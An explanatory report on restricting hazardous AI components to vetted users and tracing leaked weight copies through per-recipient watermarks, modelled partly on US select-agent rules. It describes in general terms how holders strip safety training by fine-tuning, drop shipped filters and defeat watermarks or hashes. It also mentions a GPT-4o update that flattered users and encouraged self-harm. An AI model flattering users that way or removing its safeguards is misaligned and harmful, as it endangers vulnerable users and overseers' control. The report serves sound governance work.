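# Certifying who may download dangerous AI components, and tracing leaked copies by watermark

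## What would certified downloads and traceable copies do?

Certified download with traceable copies is a proposal for sharing AI components that are useful but too dangerous to publish. An AI component is any part of an AI system that one party can give to another: a trained model, an add-on that changes its behaviour, the code or data behind it, or a specialised tool. A body called the certifier assesses users and decides which of them count as trusted users, who may download components of a stated hazard level. The issuer, the developer or repository that distributes the files, hides a different watermark in each copy. If someone finds a leaked copy, its watermark identifies the trusted user who received it.

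Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws well enough to be dangerous if it were publicly available. Two hundred laboratories that defend hospitals, banks and power grids have good reason to hold a copy. A certifier checks the laboratories, and the developer gives each one the model's weights with a different watermark and records which laboratory received which watermark. Some months later, a copy appears on a public file-sharing site.

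Certification works mainly before the download, by keeping out everyone the certifier has refused or never assessed. The certifier can later strike a laboratory off the list, but this only stops further downloads, and the laboratory keeps the files it already has. Tracing starts after the leak. The developer fetches the file from the site, reads the hidden mark, finds copy 137 in the register and learns which laboratory received it, but the file stays on the site.

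Certification and watermarking depend on each other. A watermark can identify a real organisation only if someone checked the recipient's identity before the download. Otherwise, copy 137 may be registered to a throwaway email address. Without watermarks, a certifier has 200 possible sources for the leak and little basis for suspending any particular laboratory. Recipients who know their copy is marked may also guard it better, if they expect the mark to survive and a match to have consequences.

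### What a holder of the weights can do

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are mostly the multipliers. A small modern model has around eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The model can run from this file without any contact with its developer.

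Running such a model takes little equipment. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, ran an eight-billion-weight model from Meta on a laptop that cost about $2,500, and the model wrote a 200-word email in around 20 seconds. A model that is dangerous because it is very capable would probably be much larger and need a server. Certified laboratories would have servers, and so would some of the people who found the leaked file.

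A holder can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train its weights on new examples. According to Iofinova and colleagues, a few hours on a $1,200 graphics card are enough to fine-tune a small model on one person's writing style. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of openly available text models specifically to disable their safety training. They add that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filters that a developer ships with the weights are even easier to defeat, because the holder can leave them out.

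Several other operations matter for watermarks. Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding each weight to a coarser scale, so that a 16-bit number takes eight or four bits. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, often by setting them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Like fine-tuning, these three operations alter the numbers that hold a weight watermark but leave much of their pattern in place. In distillation, the holder collects the model's answers to a large set of questions and trains a second model to reproduce them, which transfers ability without copying any of the original weights.

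People alter models for ordinary reasons. A laboratory may quantise a model to fit its hardware, then fine-tune it on its own records of past attacks. A leaked copy can therefore be altered before it reaches an investigator, even if nobody tried to hide where it came from.

### Why nobody can recall a download

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw a version it regrets releasing. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using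 and sharing the copies they already have.

A developer can deal with two hundred known recipients more easily than with three million unknown ones. A contract could require each laboratory to delete its copy on request, and most would presumably comply. But the developer could not verify that a laboratory had kept no backup, and the contract would not bind anyone who had downloaded the file from the file-sharing site.

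Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, attributes the difficulty to weights being both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does practical work on a suitable computer. A developer who shares the file to provide the tool also gives away the information. The developer cannot later revoke that information, and nothing guarantees that a chosen group of recipients will keep it within the group. Both points apply fully to the 200 laboratories.

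*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) calls a broader version of the same worry the "access ratchet". It describes a path from a theoretical capability to sustained harm. Malicious actors first have to learn that a capability exists and believe that it could help them. They then need the skill and resources to use it, and they keep using it only if it seems worthwhile. The further a capability has moved along this path, the harder it becomes to address, and increased access generally cannot be undone. Ovadya and Whittlestone had in mind a technology spreading through society, but a leak of weights moves a capability a long way along the path at once, because whoever finds the file can skip the research and the cost of training.

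By their account, restricting access is also somewhat useful even if a copy eventually leaks, because the delay can leave time to build defences. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote. Its creators had not shared the code, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. With the hypothetical hacking model, the certified laboratories can use the months before a leak to find and repair flaws. The argument is weaker if a rival developer is about to publish something equivalent.

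### Output watermarks, weight watermarks and signatures

Much of what people read about AI watermarks concerns output watermarks, which are signals in the text or images a model produces, and not the watermarks used to trace leaked copies. For text, the software that picks each next word slightly favours certain choices, and a detector that knows the pattern can recognise it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says output watermarks can help trace generated material back to the system that made it, but are not tamper-proof. Paraphrasing can remove a mark from text, and ordinary JPEG compression can remove some marks from images. Legal duties to mark AI content also concern outputs. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that the marking obligations in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act apply even to open-source systems, which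 the Act otherwise largely exempts.

An ordinary output watermark would be of little use to the developer in the example, because it links a text to a model and all 200 laboratories hold the same model. Some of these watermarks also depend on software that runs while the model generates text, and Casper and colleagues note that a user who holds the weights can disable it. Output watermarks can, however, carry over to another model trained on marked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports cases in which a detector found the signal in the new model with high statistical confidence (p below one in a million), although only 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the mark. That could help to expose distillation, but an identical mark in every copy would still not identify which laboratory's copy was used.

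A weight watermark is part of the model itself, either a pattern in its numbers or an unusual behaviour that it learned. If every copy carries the same watermark, called a universal watermark, the owner can prove that a stolen model is theirs but cannot tell which recipient's copy was stolen. *EmbTracker* (2026) addresses this problem in federated learning, where many parties jointly train a model without pooling their data and each receives a copy. The proposal for certified downloads needs a recipient watermark, which differs from copy to copy and which many papers call a fingerprint.

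An issuer can make 200 differently marked copies without training the model 200 times. For instance, it can rearrange the weights differently in each copy without changing the function they compute, or switch on a different combination of hidden behaviours in each copy, as *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) does. Eight on-or-off marks are enough to distinguish 200 copies, because they have 256 possible combinations. A practical scheme would use more, so that the issuer could still identify a copy after some marks had become unreadable.

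Cryptographic signatures protect users against fake or altered models. The developer computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a system that repeats this check each time a model passes from one organisation to another and rejects unsigned files. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests that a provider could attach a hash of the weights to each run of a model, so that users know it is not an imitation. An unaltered copy leaked to a file-sharing site would still pass these checks, because it is genuine.

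If all 200 copies differ, their hashes differ too, and the developer could trace an unaltered leaked file by looking up its hash, without reading a watermark. But a careful leaker can defeat this by changing a single weight, which changes the hash completely, so a recipient watermark has to remain readable after the file has changed.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends giving valuable weights a "digital signature", meaning a hidden mark that proves authorship. This report uses "signature" only in the cryptographic sense.

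### Where the idea came from

Restricting who receives AI components is an older idea than marking each recipient's copy, and the two developed largely separately. In 2018, researchers studying how criminals and hostile states could exploit AI raised two ways to restrict access, both as questions for further work. Under "central access licensing", users would reach a capability through secure data centres, subject to terms of use and speed limits. This is hosted access: the underlying code stays with the provider, and the user downloads nothing. The second arrangement is closer to certification. Developers would share especially hazardous capabilities only with organisations or individuals that met certain criteria, such as having established security routines or consenting to random inspections. The researchers left open which criteria would establish trustworthiness, and the proposal included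 no mark to identify a member who passed the material on. They also considered controlling copying directly, with chips that would not release a copy of a model until the original had been deleted.

Ovadya and Whittlestone described certification more concretely the following year. Their options for distributing sensitive research included "release safety levels", adapted from the system by which biological laboratories handle more dangerous organisms under stricter rules. A person, or possibly an organisation, would apply to be recognised as safe and, after an audit and approval, could access all material at a given level. They listed asking each developer for each item as a separate option, and did not argue for safety levels over the alternatives. They also called for prototype vetting systems, because researchers who received requests for their models were often checking applicants through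 improvised web searches. Their paper discusses watermarks only as a way to record how somebody has modified a video or an image, and includes no method for tracing a leaked model.

Shevlane then argued against giving users the files at all. A developer can restrict distribution to selected users and issue licence keys that expire, but he judged such controls less secure on the user's own machine than on a server, where the developer can also monitor how people use the model. He reviewed several protections for local copies, including simplifying the model's structure to make fine-tuning harder, making the model fail if anyone alters its weights, and encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a key. These protections are meant to prevent misuse of a copy, but none of them identifies the recipient who leaked it.

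A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) listed watermarking and weight encryption among the tools available to developers. It also repeated a criticism that many existing methods for protecting intellectual property in models verify who owns a model but not who is using it. The commercial problem was proving ownership, which a single mark shared by all copies can do.

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) extend weight watermarking from protecting intellectual property to security. They argue that developers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee its use in armed conflict and therefore bear some responsibility for that use, which they can reduce by taking precautions. One precaution is to embed watermarks in the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up a model, so that investigators who obtain a misused system can establish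 its origin. Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that this requires access to the system, as in a government investigation or a military operation against a terrorist group. They expect that a mark based on the relative sizes of weights could survive fine-tuning, but they did not test one.

The watermark Trusilo and Danks proposed leads back to the original developer, so in the case of the 200 laboratories it would only confirm what the developer already knew. They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no watermarks of this kind existed, but they were mistaken. The 2023 guideline that mentions signatures cites DeepMarks, a 2019 fingerprinting system for neural networks. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) had also described a method for identifying individual recipients in federated learning. The method runs a suspect model on a set of test inputs for each participant and attributes the leak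 to the participant whose set gives the strongest response. Technical work on tracing had started years before the policy proposal, in research concerned mainly with theft.

None of these works describes the whole scheme. The closest is a paragraph by Iofinova and colleagues, who are concerned with software that imitates a particular person's writing. They observe that Hugging Face already lets publishers require registration or approval before a download, but that anyone can get around this by finding a direct copy or fine-tuned version that another user has uploaded without the same condition. They urge repositories to extend the restriction to models derived from the original, using automated checks for similarity. They add that it may be possible to alter the weights of every downloaded copy slightly, so that an unauthorised copy can be traced to its source. They do not say who should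 approve users, what standard to apply, or what should happen to a recipient when a leaked copy is traced to them.

Prominent developers of open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, have reported little use of certified downloads or traceable copies. Casper and colleagues examined the technical documentation of 16 such models or model families, including the most downloaded language models of 2025 and several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes. None of the documents mentioned staged release, which the review takes to include access for a limited group, and none mentioned watermarks or other means of tracing the model's spread. A developer might have kept a watermark secret, but because anyone could download these models, a separate mark for each copy could not have identified a vetted recipient.

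## Which AI components would be restricted to trusted users?

Most AI components would stay open to everyone under the schemes researchers have proposed so far. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) expect open release to suit most models and reserve verified downloads for those that are unusually dangerous but clearly useful to science. Deciding which components belong in that group is hard, and their names don't reliably show how dangerous they are. A plain table of laboratory measurements may give a weapons designer the one piece of information they lacked, even if a file with a more alarming name adds nothing to what anyone can already download.

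### What each component can do on its own

Full weights are the most complete component a developer could restrict, since anyone with a suitable computer and ordinary software can run them. The code that defines a model is much less useful by itself, because somebody must still train the model. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a competent user with both the code and the training data can build an equivalent model, if that user can afford the computing. Withholding the weights may therefore be enough when a model is very expensive to train, but the developer of a cheap model has to withhold the data as well.

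An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a particular base model behaves. It does nothing alone, but if the base model is public, the adapter is the only missing part, so it belongs in the same tier as the two combined. A developer could also separate hazardous abilities from a model deliberately, publishing the model and holding back the module that contains them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes research that gathers selected abilities into separate modules during training, though researchers have shown this only at small scale.

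A model with its safeguards removed saves users the work of removing them, though it has no dangerous knowledge that the original lacked. Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can strip the safeguards from a published model and upload the result, which ordinary users can then run directly. Restricting one stripped version achieves little if the original is public, because others can make another. If the original is restricted, the stripped version belongs in at least as strict a tier.

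Biological design models propose or evaluate proteins, genomes and other molecules. A malicious actor could use some of them to make a pathogen more harmful or harder to detect. Somebody still has to make and test the designs in a laboratory, whereas a hacking model's output can be used at once. Many of these tools are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing tools, of which 61.5% were fully open source. Another study found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools.

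Hazardous training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. But data on pathogens is scarce, and Carter and Butchello call it a key bottleneck, so a new pathogen dataset can matter more than a new model design.

Attack tooling is software that connects a model to scanners and other programs so that the model can carry out an intrusion in many steps. It needs a capable model, and some capable models are public. Ovadya and Whittlestone call ready-to-use software a "product hazard", because it helps people with minimal technical ability. They class models, training data and code for harmful software as "data hazards", which help people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. Biology has similar tooling. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set up tiered access to materials from a study of DNA screening, the checks that companies run before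 they make DNA to order. Carter and Butchello report that the study team feared some of the materials could help people design DNA sequences that get past those checks.

### Capability, remaining obstacles and marginal risk

An assessor would first measure what the component enables. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three methods: automated tests, attacks simulated by experts, and trials that compare people with and without the model. In one trial, novices using several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices using only internet search.

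A file that leaves the developer's servers needs a tougher test than a hosted model. Tse and colleagues would have assessors tamper with the weights, as a well-resourced attacker would, and measure the most dangerous ability they can extract. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text. Because a test that limits text can therefore understate the danger, a low score is less conclusive than a high one.

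The assessor must then ask what a misuser would still need. Zhang describes misusers by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, the levels for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to more than six months.

A single label such as "moderately capable" would hide the difference between the two attackers Zhang profiles. The first is a radicalised microbiology researcher who acts alone, with access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. This person already knows the field, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using trained biologists as stand-ins. The second is a group of five criminals with more money and better AI skills but little knowledge of their target, so the test for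 them is whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

Developers' own policies are often no more precise than that. Zhang surveyed twelve and found that one company, Magic, specified a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term.

The profiles can be checked against past attacks. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Most of those groups could have afforded a component that runs on a rented server, but not one that needs a million dollars of computing.

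Finally, the assessor estimates marginal risk, the harm a component adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. The estimate depends on which tools the assessor compares the component with. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, which makes it look dangerous. But other leading open-weight models scored about the same, so its release seems less important. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

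Two assessors can also disagree without noticing. If one has a beginner in mind and the other an expert, they will estimate marginal risk from different starting points, and Zhang argues that nobody can compare their estimates until both assessors state their assumptions.

The value of restricting data depends partly on what people can already legally obtain. A memo from EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, explains that US rules on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins govern possession of the agents themselves. The rules do not cover their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. Restricting another copy of a public sequence would do very little to prevent misuse. Restricting new measurements of how changes to a pathogen affect its behaviour could do more, because they might not be available from any public source.

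### What the published frameworks use as criteria

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. The developer would support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims to evidence. Above a safety threshold, only credentialed researchers would get verified downloads, and other users could work with the models in closed test environments. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers. They leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

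Tse and colleagues are more specific about what goes into the judgement. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables and how much harm society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. They set no numerical cut-off and ask for one overall judgement, which then places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, because the risk would remain acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning.
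- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. Tse and colleagues name controlled download for approved users among the options a developer should consider.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The framework cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and finally published the full weights, so the restriction was temporary. Because Z.AI helped write the framework, the example illustrates it but does not independently test it.

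Zhang's taxonomy classifies misusers, not components, and omits release policy by design. It fits inside the framework by Tse and colleagues, which has four types of misuser (ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors) but gives less detail than Zhang's about their money, time or knowledge of biology.

Certified download complicates all of these judgements because a copy can leak at any time. Few people can misuse it while it stays inside a vetted laboratory, but after a leak the possible misusers are the same as for an open release. An assessor therefore has to judge both how likely a leak is and how bad it would be. A trusted-user tier makes sense for components whose leak would be serious but tolerable. If a single leak would be intolerable, giving copies to 200 well-vetted recipients is still too dangerous.

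### Biological tools and data

The most detailed tiers come from biology. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, propose four, with different conditions for downloading a model and for using it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
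| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

From level 2 upwards, a hosted tool is subject to the conditions of the level below, because the host can monitor how people use it. At levels 3 and 4, the licence for a downloaded model should forbid users from passing the model on.

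The level depends first on how far someone could misuse the tool in specific ways. Three further factors can raise it: new experimental data in training or validation, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. A model that predicts whether proteins will bind to each other is at level 1. A large general model of protein or genome sequences is at level 2 if nobody has validated it in experiments. A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity is at level 3, even though it probably doesn't work for any other virus. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants.

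*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also considers how accessible a capability is and how serious its consequences would be. Its highest tier includes AI that runs laboratory work by itself, because the risk grows with the system's autonomy, not with the sophistication of any single result.

Other researchers would restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five levels, each with its own technical restrictions, according to how much training on the data is likely to contribute to a model's dangerous abilities. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed such a framework, whose designers want to keep most biological data open and protect only the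 small portion that materially increases the potential for misuse. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans tiers for both data and AI tools on its pandemic preparedness platform.

These restrictions would do the most harm in an outbreak, when researchers everywhere need data on a dangerous pathogen quickly. A tiered system for data therefore needs an emergency route that grants access in hours rather than months.

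### Three invented components

Suppose a certifier uses three tiers: open release, download by trusted users, and no download. Its assessors test hacking ability with 100 simulated intrusions and give every model the same tools and budget.

The first component is an adapter that helps a small public model exploit known software flaws. The base model completes 20 of the intrusions alone and 45 with the adapter, but another freely available model that runs on the same laptop completes 47. Because the adapter adds almost nothing to what the public already has, the assessors put it in the open tier. Without the other model, they would probably have restricted the adapter to trusted users.

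The second is the full set of weights for the hacking model that the 200 laboratories want. With its safeguards removed, the model completes 80 intrusions. In a separate trial, beginners who rent a server and use the model break into test networks that beginners using the best public model fail to break into. This evidence rules out open release. But the laboratories need to run the model inside networks without an internet connection, and they can reduce the damage from a later leak by repairing flaws in the meantime, so the assessors choose the trusted-user tier.

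The third is a dataset from new experiments on how changes to a high-risk virus affect its spread. The assessors retrain a public model on it, which takes two days on a rented machine. The retrained model predicts the effect of changes that were not in its training data, while the original does little better than chance. Someone misusing the data would still need a laboratory and considerable skill, which makes harm less likely. But the possible harm is very large, no public source has equivalent data, and nobody can repair people's bodies the way they repair software. The assessors therefore allow no downloads, and approved researchers send their analyses to a secure server that holds the data.

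The last two decisions depend on test scores, how bad a leak would be, and whether users can do their work without a copy. Other assessors could reasonably decide differently from the same scores.

### Harmless parts and gradual progress

Ovadya and Whittlestone warn of a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that each seem innocent can enable serious misuse when combined. Tiers for individual components do not address this risk. For example, developers can filter hazardous material out of a model's training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable protections for open weights. The model may then pass every test but still be able to use hazardous information that somebody gives it later, so a safe model and a collection of technical documents may together enable misuse that neither could enable alone.

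Assessors cannot test every combination, because a catalogue of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Assessors could test each new component with a short list of things it is likely to be combined with, such as the strongest public models, the most popular software for running them as agents, and related components in the restricted tiers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* partly does this by rating protein design as a moderate risk, but as a leading concern when the user also has access to DNA synthesis.

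Unlike a public repository, a certifier can record which restricted components each trusted user already has. It could then refuse to release a component that would be dangerous in combination with them. This would not work under the "release safety levels" that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, where approval at a level gives access to everything at that level. Approving each project separately keeps more control but takes more work. Neither approach stops two trusted users from sharing their components, or a missing component from becoming public later.

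Ovadya and Whittlestone's "slow drip problem" is that research can become dangerous through many small advances, none of which is an obvious place to draw a line. Judging each release by its marginal risk can make this worse. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best public one. If each new model scores four points higher and becomes the baseline for the next, ten releases raise the best public score by 40 points without breaking the rule.

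Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A certifier could also keep a second, fixed baseline, such as what a beginner could do with the tools available on a particular date. The two baselines will sometimes conflict. A component may be far above the fixed baseline but add nothing to what is already public, so restricting it would inconvenience researchers and stop almost nobody. The fixed baseline matters most for leading developers, whose releases set the moving baseline.

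### When an equivalent becomes public

Restrictions lose much of their purpose once anyone can download something equally capable. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that a developer can reassess a restricted item at set intervals (every two months, in their example) or release it after a particular event, such as someone else replicating the work. Because open models are improving quickly, a certifier would need to do both.

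Before lowering a component's tier because a rival has announced an equivalent, the assessors should run the same tests on the supposed equivalent and check that it needs no more skill, money or hardware. The laboratories' copies of the hacking model would still be dangerous if a public model matched it only on a $10 million cluster. If the restricted component itself leaks and spreads widely, the restriction protects little, but lowering the tier at once would reward a recipient who leaked it to escape the rules. The certifier could lower the tier only after independent tests showed that the leaked file was complete and easy to obtain, and still pursue whoever leaked it.

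A component may also need to move to a stricter tier, since new tooling can make an old model more dangerous. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change in training, tools or method of release. Moving an open component to a stricter tier does not recall existing copies, so Tse and colleagues would rely on other measures, such as action by hosting platforms. Moving a restricted component up stops new downloads, and the certifier at least knows whom to ask to delete existing copies. This is a reason to start with the stricter tier when the evidence is unclear.

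## How could a user earn, keep and lose trusted status?

Once assessors have put a component in the trusted-user tier, a certifier has to decide who qualifies. Governments and companies already make similar decisions about dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA, and their rules cover most of the steps a certifier would need. The most complete example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who in the United States may possess agents such as anthrax and Ebola virus. At the end of 2024 it had 8,902 approved people and 230 registered institutions, which is close to the 200 laboratories that want the hacking model.

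### Applying for a copy

Suppose one of those laboratories has six staff and protects a group of hospitals. It starts by registering. On the pathogen programme's form, applicants list the facility, the agents, the people who will have access, the work and the rooms where it will happen. A form for weights could require much the same details, with machines in place of rooms. Registration also settles who is in charge before anything goes wrong. eCFR's *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires each institution to name a Responsible Official. If that person leaves, the institution may keep using its material only if it appoints another approved official.

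The certifier next checks that applicants are who they claim to be, a step called identity proofing. It compares each person's face with their documents, then contacts the laboratory using details it has found independently, since an impostor could supply an accomplice's phone number. The US health department (HHS, 2023) recommends that sellers of synthetic DNA verify the identity of every customer who places an order.

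The certifier then checks affiliation and sanctions for known signs of bad intent. The employer confirms that the person works there, and the certifier searches sanctions lists for the laboratory and its owners. For a private company, the pathogen rules extend the check to anyone who owns at least half of it or manages its work with the pathogens. This makes it harder to apply through a front company, although an investor with 49% and no management role would avoid the check. The FBI also searches electronic records on each individual. This finds convictions and indictments, but a person with bad intentions and a clean record will pass.

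Asking applicants to state their purpose can expose some of the people whom the records miss. Under the HHS guidance, DNA sellers identify every customer but investigate whether an order is legitimate only if it contains a worrying sequence. Everything in the trusted-user tier is hazardous, so a certifier would need to ask every applicant. The answer should be specific enough to check. "Security research" fits almost anyone, but if an applicant says "testing 14 hospital networks that have no internet connection, until June", the certifier can call the networks' owners. The certifier can also use the answers to identify honest applicants who could do their work through hosted access.

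Inspecting the place where the copy will be held helps prevent carelessness and theft. A pathogen certificate covers one physical location, named agents and named activities, and inspectors visit before the programme issues it. eCFR's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, the parallel rules for plant pathogens, also requires a written security plan. The plan must cover lost keys and passwords, changes of staff, malicious software and outside network connections, and the institution must test it in a drill at least once a year. At the hospital laboratory, an inspector might look for a server with no internet connection, encrypted disks, a log of everyone who loads the weights, and a way to stop staff copying them to a portable drive.

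The laboratory then signs an agreement not to pass the weights on, to report a suspected leak at once, to admit inspectors and to delete the copy when the project ends. This mostly addresses carelessness, because people can't later claim they didn't know the rules, but a malicious applicant will sign anyway. Having the institution sign as well as the researcher helps, because the institution has more to lose. For sensitive genomic data, for example, the US National Institutes of Health requires an official of the researcher's institution to endorse the request, and a committee checks that the project fits what the sample donors agreed to.

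The certifier guards against stolen credentials by tying each one to a named person, for example by giving them a hardware key that approves downloads. The plant-pathogen rules forbid sharing keycards or passwords and require people to report a loss immediately. A certifier could also require two people to approve each download, so that one stolen key is not enough.

It is not obvious which people to name. eCFR's *§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* treats a person as having access to a pathogen if they could gain possession of it, even if they never touch it. By that standard, anyone who administers the server and can read its disks has access to the weights. The laboratory with six researchers might have ten people to vet, and more if it rents the server from a cloud company.

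Finally, the issuer prepares a copy with its own watermark, records the mark and the file's hash under the laboratory's name, and sends the file through a single-use link. The laboratory then confirms the hash, to prevent a mix-up in the register that could later lead investigators to the wrong laboratory. The pathogen programme also authorises each transfer separately. It approved 231 in 2024, and laboratories cancelled 47 of these before shipping anything.

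### Keeping trusted status

Even a perfect check at application becomes outdated as staff leave, fall into debt or come to resent their employer, and as laboratories move their servers. The pathogen rules therefore limit approval to three years for both institutions and individuals. During that time, an institution must report immediately when it ends someone's access, and give the reason.

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and its rules allow unannounced ones. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, taking an average of 19 business days each. A certifier with 200 laboratories should expect to employ full-time inspectors.

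The certifier should also expect laboratories to change their plans often. In 2024 the pathogen programme approved 960 amendments that needed its review, about four per institution, and 551 of them modified a description of the work or its attachments. If the certifier takes months over each change, some laboratories will start the new work without asking. It should handle routine changes quickly and reserve full review for a new site or a substantially different purpose.

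A trusted user's change of intent is the hardest failure to catch, because record searches find it only after the person does something that leaves a record. Colleagues may notice sooner. Institutions must tell staff how to reach government hotlines for anonymous reports, but these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. That could mean there was little to report, or that people are reluctant to report colleagues. The plant-pathogen rules also require a full inventory audit of a lead researcher's material when they arrive or leave, and departure is an obvious time to take something.

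The programme's record looks good at first sight. In 2024 institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and the institution recovered the material in the ninth. The incidents the programme reported to the FBI included a trespasser, a suspected phishing email and material found outside its registered space. None of the 273 reported releases, which include spills and needlestick injuries, caused illness, and unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them.

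This record is less reassuring for AI. An inventory audit can detect a stolen vial because the vial is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. An auditor can check the hash of the laboratory's copy, read the access logs and search all declared storage, and still miss a copy on a drive at someone's home. Even for pathogens, a thief could take a little of a culture and grow more, so the absence of reported thefts does not prove that none happened.

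### Revocation and appeal

Most problems would not justify revocation. The pathogen programme can suspend all or part of an institution's registration, revoke it, refer the case for possible fines, or let the institution follow a corrective plan. An institution that declines a corrective plan is expected to fix the problem within 30 days. In 2024 one institution entered a plan, and the programme suspended or revoked no registrations.

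When the authorities revoke a registration for plant pathogens, the institution must stop using the material immediately, secure it and dispose of it as instructed. The rule for human pathogens, which FindLaw reproduces, imposes the same duties. For the hacking model, the certifier would cancel the laboratory's credentials and the issuer would refuse further downloads, including new versions and adapters. They could do this without the laboratory's help because they control the list of users and the download server. But the copy already on the laboratory's server would keep working until the laboratory deleted it.

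Pathogen laboratories that give up their registration must document that they destroyed all their material or transferred it to another registered institution. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew. A certifier can ask for the same kind of documents from a user who gives up trusted status, but they would cover only the copies of the AI components that the user admits to having.

Revocation therefore works best against a laboratory that wants something more from the issuer. A laboratory that relies on each new version of the model, for example, has a strong reason to cooperate. Someone who wanted a single copy to sell loses nothing when the certifier withdraws their status, so only legal penalties could deter them.

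The person who loses access may also be innocent. CustomsMobile's *§ 73.20*, a copy of the appeal rule for human pathogens, gives an institution 30 days to appeal a refusal, suspension or revocation of its registration, and gives an individual 180 days to appeal a decision about their own access. The health secretary's decision is final within the agency. For institutions, the original decision stays in force during the appeal.

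While an appeal is pending, a certifier for AI components could treat downloads and existing copies differently. Blocking downloads for a few weeks does the hospital laboratory little harm, so the certifier can do it on reasonable suspicion. Making the laboratory delete a model it uses to protect hospitals could do real damage, needlessly if the suspicion is wrong. The certifier could instead let a second laboratory supervise the copy until the appeal ends. If there are signs that somebody inside is still leaking files, the laboratory should shut the model down at once.

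### Choosing the certifier

The developer is the obvious candidate to certify users, because it understands the component, already controls who receives it, and suffers if valuable weights leak. But a developer that earns money from each user has a reason to approve doubtful ones, and it could refuse competitors or critics for reasons unrelated to safety.

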